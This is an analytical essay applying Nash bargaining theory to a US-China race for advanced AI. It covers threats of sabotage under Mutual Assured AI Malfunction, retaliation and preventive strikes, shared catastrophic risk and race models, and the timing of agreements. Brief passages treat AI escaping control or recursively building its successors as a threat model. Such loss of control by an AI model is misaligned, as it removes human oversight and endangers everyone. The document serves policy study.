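Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended bargaining theory to cases in which threats matter. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the extended theory in two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. Then the parties choose the best joint outcome and share what they gain over that point.

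The result is simple if both parties are indifferent to risk and can transfer payoffs to each other one for one. Call their joint total S, and suppose their threats would leave them with A and B. The surplus is S − A − B, and each party gets half of it on top of its disagreement payoff. The first party therefore ends up with

A + (S − A − B)/2 = (S + A − B)/2

and the second with (S + B − A)/2. For a given total, only the difference between A and B affects the division. A party can therefore gain by lowering its own disagreement payoff by one unit, if this lowers the other's by two.

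Suppose the race would leave the leader with 90 of 100 units and the trailing state with 10. The formula gives the same split because there is no surplus to divide. Now suppose the trailing state can reduce the leader's share by 40 units while losing 5 of its own. Carrying out this threat would leave the leader with 50 and the trailing state with 5, so the trailing state's share of a deal rises to (100 + 5 − 50)/2, or 27.5 units. The gain of 17.5 is half the difference between the two losses, so the threat helps the trailing state only if the leader would lose more.

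This kind of power can be hard to see. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players seem to be in identical positions, and neither can guarantee itself more than 0. But one of them has a strategy that always leaves it one unit ahead of the other. Together they can earn 3 units, and under Nash's theory the player with that strategy gets 2 of them.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that when players can make side payments, the solutions that Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed are all the same. The formula therefore holds under any of these theories, provided the parties are willing to carry out their threats.

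### Would the trailing state go through with it?

If the leader ignored the threat in this example, the trailing state would lose 5 of its 10 units by carrying it out and gain nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked how people commit themselves to threats, whereas cooperative game theory had assumed that they could. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) recounts that Selten noticed this gap in 1964.

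Schelling emphasised that a party can win concessions by worsening its own options. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops, so that the enemy will believe they won't retreat. A government could similarly try to make its sabotage automatic, but a false alarm might then trigger it.

Reputation may also help. According to *Bargaining Reputation and Equilibrium Selection Repeated Games* (2007), a party in a repeated game can secure almost its full share under Nash's theory by insisting on exactly that share and carrying out the threat Nash recommends until the other side gives in. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) likewise finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original game. These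 results fit a long campaign of minor interference better than a single attack that could decide the race.

The trailing state needs no such devices if sabotage would leave it better off. Suppose an attack would set the leader back enough to change the odds to 60:40 but also shrink the total from 100 units to 80. The leader could then expect 48 units and the trailing state 32. Since 32 is more than the 10 it would otherwise get, the trailing state would attack unless it had a better offer.

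| Threat | Without a deal | With a deal | Would the trailing state carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 and 10 | 90 and 10 | |
| Costs the leader 40 and the trailing state 5 | 50 and 5 | 72.5 and 27.5 | No |
| Resets the odds to 60:40 and the total to 80 | 48 and 32 | 58 and 42 | Yes |

The trailing state gets 42 units on the assumption that the two sides split the surplus. If it can attack only by leaving the talks for good, it would instead get 32 units under the outside option principle, and the leader would get 68. Under either rule, 32 is the least the trailing state would accept.

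The less the trailing state expects to get from the race, the more tempting an attack is. If losing were mild enough to make the race worth 30 units to it, an attack worth 32 would hardly justify the danger. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines which conditions make states attack to stop a rival's rise. Its main finding, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The same beliefs lead people to expect a disagreement point of 90 to 10.

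### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers are already in a position like this one. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is complete. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

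Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the project's developers kept control of the AI. If they lost control, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept it, the other states would be at their mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are easy to disrupt and very hard to protect. They estimate that moving a data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long. They therefore think deterrence can work without lengthy treaty negotiations, provided that states recognise their situation.

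Translated into bargaining theory, *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that any power able to sabotage the leader has a minimum share of the future well above its odds of winning, such as 32 units instead of 10, though the paper doesn't calculate shares itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections of a rival's projects. They also write that after tensions have eased, states could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

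They deny advocating attacks and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney still find it unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of the idea replied in the comments that it is both. The forecast is that large AI projects are vulnerable today, and the recommendation is that states should keep them vulnerable as the technology changes.

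The trailing state's 42 units will last only if the forecast comes true and the recommendation is followed. But in this example the leader gives up 32 units by remaining vulnerable, so it has a strong reason to protect itself. It might hold back if it feared that rivals would attack while it was still building the protection.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that even a credible threat might not stop a determined leader, because halting its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats would still be useful because the leader would have to spend resources on protection and its rivals could push it towards less dangerous methods.

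Bargaining theory suggests another reply to the objection, which is strongest if the rivals demand a halt and offer nothing in return. In the example, the leader would have 48 units after an attack and 58 under the deal, so it does better to settle. A threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to work when it comes with an offer to share what the leader would have won.

### Knowing when to act

A state that wants to stop a bid for dominance must first recognise it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Or it might overlook a new model design that puts China far ahead. Counting chips and data centres would not reveal such a design. In January 2025, the Chinese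 company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

The stakes make false alarms more likely. Suppose that stopping a real bid would gain the trailing state 22 units, the difference between 32 and 10, and that attacking a harmless project would cost it 10. If p is the probability that the bid is real, attacking is worthwhile on average when

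22p > 10(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 31%. A state following this rule could attack a project that it thought was probably harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to a mistaken attack, but they blame this danger on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks would reduce it. That is a fair defence of inspections. But a trailing state gains leverage only if the leader believes its rival can tell when to attack, so the present lack of visibility still weakens the trailing state's bargaining position.

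Wildeford and Delaney add that there is no obvious line for the leader to cross. AI improves in small steps that are harder to recognize than a missile launch, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name a line, an "intelligence recursion," in which a large number of AI systems develop their successors with full autonomy. They also say that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

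Full autonomy may be a difficult line to monitor, because laboratories can approach it gradually. If AI is already doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's study suggests it might be, some of the acceleration would come before anyone crossed the line. The critic David Abecassis argues that rivals could then have only days or weeks before a recursion produced superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier line if those projections proved too optimistic.

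### Retaliation against the saboteur

The leading state could also threaten to punish an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

To see how this affects the bargaining, suppose an attack succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the race unchanged. Suppose also that the leader's retaliation costs the trailing state R units whether or not the attack succeeds, and costs the leader nothing. An attack is then worth

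10 + 22q − R

to the trailing state, which will attack only if 22q is greater than R. Retaliation that costs more than 22 units deters even an attack that is certain to succeed. If R is 11, the attack must have a better than even chance of success.

The trailing state's share can fall suddenly when its threat stops being credible. With R at 11 and q just above 50%, an attack leaves the trailing state with about 10 units and the leader with about 69, so the formula gives the trailing state about 20.5 units in a deal. If q falls just below 50%, the leader can dismiss the threat and the trailing state's share drops back to 10 units. Small changes in each side's view of the other's defences could halve the trailing state's share.

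Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. This answers the complaint that a saboteur might remain hidden, but it doesn't show that a saboteur would dare to attack if it expected to be identified. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that a leader could plausibly protect its project by threatening all-out retaliation, although this would be destabilising.

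The leader's threat to retaliate is hard to make credible, because retaliating after an attack won't bring the project back and could start a wider war. A trailing state has the same commitment problem when its sabotage would hurt itself.

A leader could also strike first. One American analyst argued in 2026 that the US government should, in some circumstances, consider preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Under Nash's formula, the leader would gain little by threatening only the trailing state's AI programme. Even if it could wipe out the trailing state's 10 units while losing 2 of its own, its share would rise only from 90 to 94. The leader would gain much more by destroying the trailing state's best source of leverage, its ability to sabotage, because the leader's share would then rise from 58 to 90.

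### Why spoiler capacity may disappear

Some doubts about MAIM concern whether an attack would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could spread their computing over many sites, rebuild what they lost or move training elsewhere. Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

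Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day projects are much easier to disrupt than this, because they depend on huge facilities, lax security and fragile supply chains. There is little evidence from conflicts. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so governments already treat such buildings as targets. But hitting a few sites in small countries is much easier than stopping a superpower's AI programme.

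Even if sabotage would work now, it may not work later. Mazarr points out that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. The following figures use the example in which successful sabotage resets the odds to 60:40, without any retaliation:

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Value of attacking to the trailing state | Its share of a deal |
|---|---|---|
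| 100% | 32 | 42 |
| 50% | 21 | 26 |
| 25% | 15.5 | 18 |
| 10% | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 |

This decline gives a trailing state a reason to act early. If it expects its chance of success to fall from 100% to 25% over a year, an attack is worth 32 units now and 15.5 later, so it would rather attack now than wait for a deal worth 18. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing those rivals' best models.

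Mazarr doubts that such a sharp deadline will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. But small steps can add up quickly. At the doubling rate METR found, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year.

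Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its own programmes, keep up with China, and preserve its ability to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly aim to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient.

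These proposals could prevent a war, but they would also weaken the trailing state's bargaining position. If the leader became immune to sabotage while the race remained as lopsided as in the example, the trailing state's share would fall from 42 units to 10. It would have little reason to accept this unless it shared Mazarr's view that the leader's advantage would be limited. The leader would benefit from resilience even if it never feared a surprise attack.

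Both sides would also have reason to spend heavily on this contest. A reliable ability to sabotage is worth up to 32 units to the trailing state, the difference between 42 and 10, and removing it is worth as much to the leader. Agreeing to use bargaining rules that ignore threats would remove this incentive, but a state whose share depends on threats may not want to agree.

### Who has nothing to threaten with

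MAIM describes a relationship between powers that can sabotage each other's AI projects. Most countries lack this ability, and so do most people in the countries that have it. A trailing laboratory might have the technical ability to sabotage a rival in the same country, but its government could prosecute it.

Kohlberg and Neyman show how strongly such costs reduce a spoiler's power. In one of their examples, a regulator can block the output of a very large number of people. If blocking it costs the regulator almost nothing, the position is worth about 25% of the total output. If the regulator can expect a punishment equal to a fraction c of the output it destroys, its share falls to

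(1 − c)² / 4

of the total. With a punishment equal to half the damage, this is 6.25%, and it reaches zero when the punishment equals the damage.

Weak parties gain little from the power to block something if they can only use it together. If either of two regulators can block the output alone, their positions are worth a combined 42% of it. If the output is blocked only when both refuse, their positions are worth a combined 8.5%. Two small countries that could disrupt a leader only by acting together would be in the second situation, leaving aside any losses of their own.

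Those without the ability to sabotage may also lose out because of other parties' threats. In another example, four players can each have 1 unit, but one of them can reduce everyone's payoff to zero. Kohlberg and Neyman's solution gives that player 1.5 units and each of the others about 0.83, so the other three lose equally, though none of them has threatened anyone. A deal between two rival powers could similarly leave less for countries that took no part in the race.

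Hendrycks and colleagues propose one way to give ordinary people some leverage. A government could give each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. They compare this to workers' power to withhold labour, which automation would erode. The keys would help citizens bargain only as long as the government could not override them.

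## Does a shared risk of catastrophe make the shares more equal?

A country with no means of sabotage may still have some leverage if racing is dangerous in itself. A race could end in war, or in AI that nobody controls, and either could ruin the leader along with everyone else. The party that expected to win has the most to lose, so it should be willing to concede the most to avoid a race.

### What the leader has at risk

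Suppose racing destroys everything with probability k, an agreement removes that risk, and both parties value every unit equally. If the leader would win a safe race with probability p, it can expect a share of (1 − k)p from racing, and the trailing party can expect (1 − k)(1 − p). These add up to 1 − k, so the surplus from an agreement is k. Nash's rule gives each party half of it, which makes the trailing party's share

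(1 − k)(1 − p) + k/2

This equals (1 − p) + k(p − 1/2). If p is 0.9, each percentage point of risk adds 0.4 percentage points to the trailing party's share.

| Chance that racing destroys everything | Trailing party's share, leader at 90% | Trailing party's share, leader at 99% | Outside option principle, leader at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 15% | 16% | 8.4% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 22% | 15.7% | 37% |
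| 50% | 30% | 25.5% | 50% |

When k is 30%, the danger reduces the leader's 90 units by 27 and the trailing party's 10 units by 3. The trailing party gains half the difference between these losses, or 12 units, in the negotiated split, just as it would from a threat of sabotage. It gains this without threatening anything, as long as both sides would race if the talks failed.

As the leader becomes certain to win, the trailing party's share falls to k/2, where k is the risk that racing ends in shared ruin. Without that risk, the share would fall to zero. If k were 30%, a state with no chance of winning could still get 15% of the resources.

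The severity of the catastrophe affects the shares under the logarithmic utility of Forethought's model, but not under linear utility. With linear utility, if both parties regard extinction as much worse than losing the race, racing becomes less attractive to both by the same amount, and the shares under Nash's rule depend only on the difference between their payoffs from racing. With logarithmic utility, a 15% risk of catastrophe raises the trailing country's share from 11.5% to about 22% if both countries think catastrophe is no worse than losing, and to about 27% if they think it is as far below losing as losing is below winning.

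### If the danger remains, or the parties disagree about it

A real agreement would probably leave some danger, for instance because both countries would keep developing AI, but more slowly. If the remaining risk is r, the formula still works with (k − r)/(1 − r) in place of k. An agreement that lowers the risk from 30% to 20% gives the trailing party 15%, instead of the 22% it would get if the agreement removed all the risk. An agreement that leaves the risk at 30% gives it 10%, the same as if racing were safe.

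The parties may also disagree about how dangerous racing is. If kL is the leader's estimate and kT the trailing party's, the trailing party's share is

1/2 × [1 + (1 − kT)(1 − p) − (1 − kL)p]

With p at 0.9, this gives the following shares:

| | Trailing party's estimate is 5% | Trailing party's estimate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's estimate is 5% | 12% | 11% |
| Leader's estimate is 30% | 23% | 22% |

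The division depends almost entirely on the leader's estimate of the risk, because the leader has nine times as much to lose. If the leader thinks the risk is low, a trailing state that thinks it is high gains almost nothing, and would do very slightly better if it also thought the risk was low.

Shared danger can still allow a deal that overconfidence would otherwise prevent. Two sides that are indifferent to risk and each think they have a 70% chance of winning would both still accept 50 of the 100 units if they put the risk of ruin at 29% or more.

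### Why it pays to seem unafraid

A leader that privately puts the risk at 30% can raise its share from 78% to 89% by convincing its rival that it puts the risk at 5%. The trailing party would gain only about one percentage point from the same pretence. It would gain more by persuading the leader that the danger is real, which gives the trailing party a selfish reason to fund safety research and publish any frightening findings. Nash's theory rules out such manoeuvres because it assumes the parties already know each other's preferences, whereas governments have to guess how much their rivals fear a catastrophe.

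Schelling studied this problem between nuclear powers. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, but a state can take a step that makes war slightly more likely, such as a naval blockade, and leave the rest to chance. This is brinkmanship, and it works if the other side finds the risk unbearable first.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis, explain why a state should use the smallest threat that will work. The size of a threat wouldn't matter if it were certain to succeed, because it would never have to be carried out. But a threat can fail, or the disaster can happen by accident. The results from their model suggest that the crisis came very close to disaster.

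The side with less at stake can tolerate more risk. Suppose the leader offers 16 of 100 units, the trailing state demands 22, and the only alternative to a deal is ruin for both. The trailing state would accept up to a 27% risk of ruin to get 22 units instead of 16, while the leader would accept only about a 7% risk to keep 84 instead of 78. If both know this, the leader should give way first, which gives the leader another reason to hide its fear.

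Brinkmanship over AI could be harder to control than it was in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962, either side could lower the risk by turning its ships around, but a laboratory that has lost control of an AI system may have no way to regain it. If a government plays down the danger to strengthen its bargaining position, its own laboratories may also believe it and take fewer precautions.

### Would they race without an agreement?

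The formula assumes that the parties will race if they can't agree. If the danger is great enough, they might hold back even without an agreement, which would change the disagreement point. In Forethought's model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would rather keep its initial 10 units than race if it put the risk of catastrophe above 72%. That threshold falls to 34% if the leader thinks catastrophe is as much worse than losing as losing is than winning. If neither country would race, their fallbacks would be equal, and so would their shares.

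Most models of AI races under catastrophic risk are about this choice between racing and restraint, not about how the prize is divided. They are still useful for working out how large k is and whether it belongs in the disagreement point.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, so e measures the enmity between teams.

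Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by 0.3. If e is 1, the leading team has to cut its safety to 0.3 before its rival would rather lose than take even more risk to overtake it. The leading team still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, it can keep its safety at 0.6.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that capability can add twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution would:

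| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for anyone who wants to divide the future according to each party's odds of winning, because the parties would have to compare their capabilities first. If the talks then failed, they might race more recklessly than before.

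The model also implies that k depends partly on how the winner will treat the loser. Suppose the winner is bound by a promise to give the loser a third of the prize. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, so e falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk with two fully informed teams falls from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse such a promise, but they recommend reducing enmity through joint projects and common aims.

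### A dilemma of trust, or a race regardless

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. It argues that if both are true, a race is self-defeating. A rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the very fast progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

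They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will, so even imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to do so.

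The result depends on the numbers 10 and 2. Suppose a lone racer could take all 100 units with a 15% risk of ruin, while mutual restraint would lead to an even split. With linear utility, racing alone would be worth 85 and mutual restraint 50, so each side would want to race if the other held back. The risk would have to exceed 50% to reverse that preference. Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by assuming that states want security much more than expansion. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because it would undermine research on making AI safe.

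A state that doesn't want to expand may still fear its rival. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. If the US considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when one party wins nearly everything and all share the catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a player races. If the rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system, holding back gives up the chance to win without preventing the catastrophe. A worse catastrophe therefore widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AI even though doing so has a negative expected value. However,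 the paper finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment.

The two sides differ mainly over whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. Fear of catastrophe gives a state no reason to hold back alone if its restraint does nothing to reduce the risk. But if a careful state might still build transformative AI first, its caution could prevent the disaster.

### Four situations in a model from 2026

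*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is slower but takes no such risk, and it can still finish first.

The outcome depends on four variables. The capability gap Δ is the leader's head start. Technological uncertainty σ determines how reliably that head start leads to a win. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1. Because C can be greater than 1, catastrophe can be worse than a safe loss.

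Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Their formulas give these boundaries when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1:

| Situation | What the states do | Evenly matched | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race, depending on what each expects | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | Never | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
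| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

Subversion, in which the trailing state races while the leader pauses, would raise the trailing state's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. If this would happen without a deal, Nash's rule with linear utility gives the trailing state about 31% of the resources, compared with 16% if both would race. A leader known to be cautious would therefore have to concede more.

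Safe harmony has the opposite effect. In this model, a pause removes the danger but not the leader's head start, so the leader still has a 90% chance of winning and the trailing state's share falls back to 10%. The trailing state would get much more from a pause that froze both countries where they are, so it should care a great deal about which kind of pause it signs.

A promised share could also make a pause easier to reach. If the promise lowered W from 1 to 0.5, the trailing state in the last column would be willing to pause alongside the leader at a C of about 1.3 instead of 3.7.

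The 15% is a rough figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. Those answers concern AI in general, not the extra danger of racing, and the assumption that a pause carries no risk is generous. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These are decent evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government's C is above 1.

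### Do people avoid a loss they would all share?

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a laboratory version of this problem in 2008. Six players each start with €40, and in each of ten rounds they can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

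At a 90% risk of catastrophe, each player keeps €20 if everyone in the group pays €20, but only €4 on average if no one pays. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

People do much better when they can talk and know exactly what they have to avoid. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip a group bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

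| What the players knew | Average number of chips bought | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 151 | Eight avoided the loss |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | All ten avoided the loss |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 77 | One reduced the risk, to 93% |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | Three reduced the risk, at best to 80% |

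Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold. With a known threshold, a player whose group is just short of 150 chips can save €15 by buying the last few. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 reduces the risk by only one percentage point. Such a chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the whole group, but only €0.20 to the player who buys it. Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others and then mostly bought less than they had pledged.

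Barrett points out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a known threshold effectively enforces an agreement, because any party that cheats brings the disaster on itself. Some of this enforcement can survive if the range of uncertainty is narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested several ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% of groups did when the range was 145 to 155.

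Later warnings may also help somewhat. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss if they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance if it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Groups that learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132 had a 61% chance, though with so few groups the improvement could be luck. Only a fifth of these groups paid enough to be completely safe, although about $2 more from each player would have been enough for most of the rest.

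A race for AI looks more like the games with an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how capable an AI has to be, or how many safety tests a laboratory has to skip, before a disaster follows. Governments could agree that catastrophe would be terrible and still each take one more step. The problem should be milder with two states than with ten players, since each of two equal states bears half of the harm it risks. It would get worse as more states and laboratories joined.

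### Who pays to avoid the disaster?

The bargaining formula predicts that the party with more to lose will make the larger concessions. Experiments with unequal players give only limited support for this. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players between €20 and €60 to start with, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* examined a similar game. Both found that the burden fell unfairly, and the second reported that the poor contributed disproportionately. But players in these games could only pay into a common fund and could not demand part of each other's money in return for cooperating.

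Communication can shift more of the burden to richer players. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three of six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players who still had more money went on contributing much less than the others. When players could announce their intended contributions, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones trusted them, and many more groups succeeded.

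Shares may become less equal when people choose someone else to play for them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports on 630 students who played for the same kind of shared target. An extortioner in such a game contributes less than a fair share and relies on the others to make up the difference because they would otherwise lose everything. If voters also choose extortioners as leaders, the governments in AI talks may be harder to frighten than the people they represent, or at least better at looking unafraid.

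## When is an agreement worth most?

The calculations so far use the odds of winning on the day of the talks. Those odds will change as training runs succeed or fail, and one side's chance may eventually reach 100%. The parties can sign a deal while nobody knows who will win, or wait until they know more.

### A certain fifth or a one-in-five chance of everything

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could bind themselves in advance so that whichever wins the race to superintelligence respects the other's sovereignty and shares the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning should favor this if it prefers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. In Forethought's model, the guaranteed share is 2,000 of the 10,000 units, but the country would accept about 6 guaranteed units in place of its gamble, because the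 gamble would leave it with almost nothing four times out of five.

The leader also has reason to insure against losing. With an 80% chance of winning, it values racing at 1,585 units and would much rather have 8,000 for certain. Once it has won, it has all 10,000 units and could only lose by sharing them. Forethought compares this to house insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

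The same is true within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government. That agreement will be harder to reach once people can see who would belong to the group.

### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

Forethought proves that in its model, delay reduces the expected surplus, whatever the odds are today. The proof starts from the fact that a forecast using all the evidence already includes any expected change. If both countries have made such a forecast and put the leader's chance at 80%, they can't expect it to be 85% next year. The chance may rise or fall, but the average of its possible future values, weighted by their probabilities, must be 80%. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

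The next step concerns the surplus, which at odds p is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

This function is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards at every value of p. Starting from 80%, a rise to 90% reduces the surplus by 2,392 units, while a fall to 70%, in the trailing side's favour, adds only 944. If the two are equally likely, the expected surplus next year is 7,685 units, compared with 8,409 today. Because the function is concave, the expected surplus shrinks from any starting point when a rise and a fall of the same size are equally likely.

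By this argument, late 2026 was a good time to start talking, because the leads were short. Prospects for diplomacy on AI have also improved since American and Chinese leaders discussed it in Beijing in May, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

The idea that news removes the chance to insure predates its application to AI. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yıldız (2002) studied two risk-averse people who own assets with uncertain payouts. They lose only the chance to insure each other by waiting, and this loss is enough to make immediate agreement an equilibrium. The result requires that they can write contracts about every relevant event and that each offer expires before the next news arrives.

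If offers stay open longer, there may be no deal. A trailing state with an open offer of 20% could wait a year, then refuse if it had pulled ahead and accept if it had fallen further behind. A leader that foresaw this would have little reason to make the offer.

### Who gains by holding out

One party can gain by waiting even when the surplus shrinks. Suppose the parties will split the surplus equally whenever they sign. In the example, the least the leader would accept is 1,585 units today but averages 2,306 next year, because a rise to 90% adds far more to it than a fall to 70% takes away. This increase is larger than the leader's loss from sharing a smaller surplus.

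The table compares a deal today with the guaranteed amount each side would value as highly as signing next year.

| | Deal today | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, halving the surplus | 5,789 | 6,091 |
| Trailing party, halving the surplus | 4,211 | 3,759 |
| Leader, Nash's rule | 7,848 | 7,804 |
| Trailing party, Nash's rule | 2,152 | 1,895 |

If the two parties split the surplus equally, the leader gains about 300 units by waiting and the trailing party loses about 450. The trailing party can offer the leader an extra 350 units to sign now, which leaves both better off than if they waited. Forethought argues more generally that an early deal preserves value that waiting would destroy, and that some of this value can compensate the leader. Under Nash's rule, the leader needs no compensation because it loses by waiting, though very little.

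States may still hold out for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states bargain harder when they expect a deal to last. If a state loses 10 units by delaying a deal for a year but gains one extra unit a year from better terms, holding out is worthwhile for a 30-year treaty but not for a five-year one. By this logic, a permanent division of space would give states the strongest reason to hold out.

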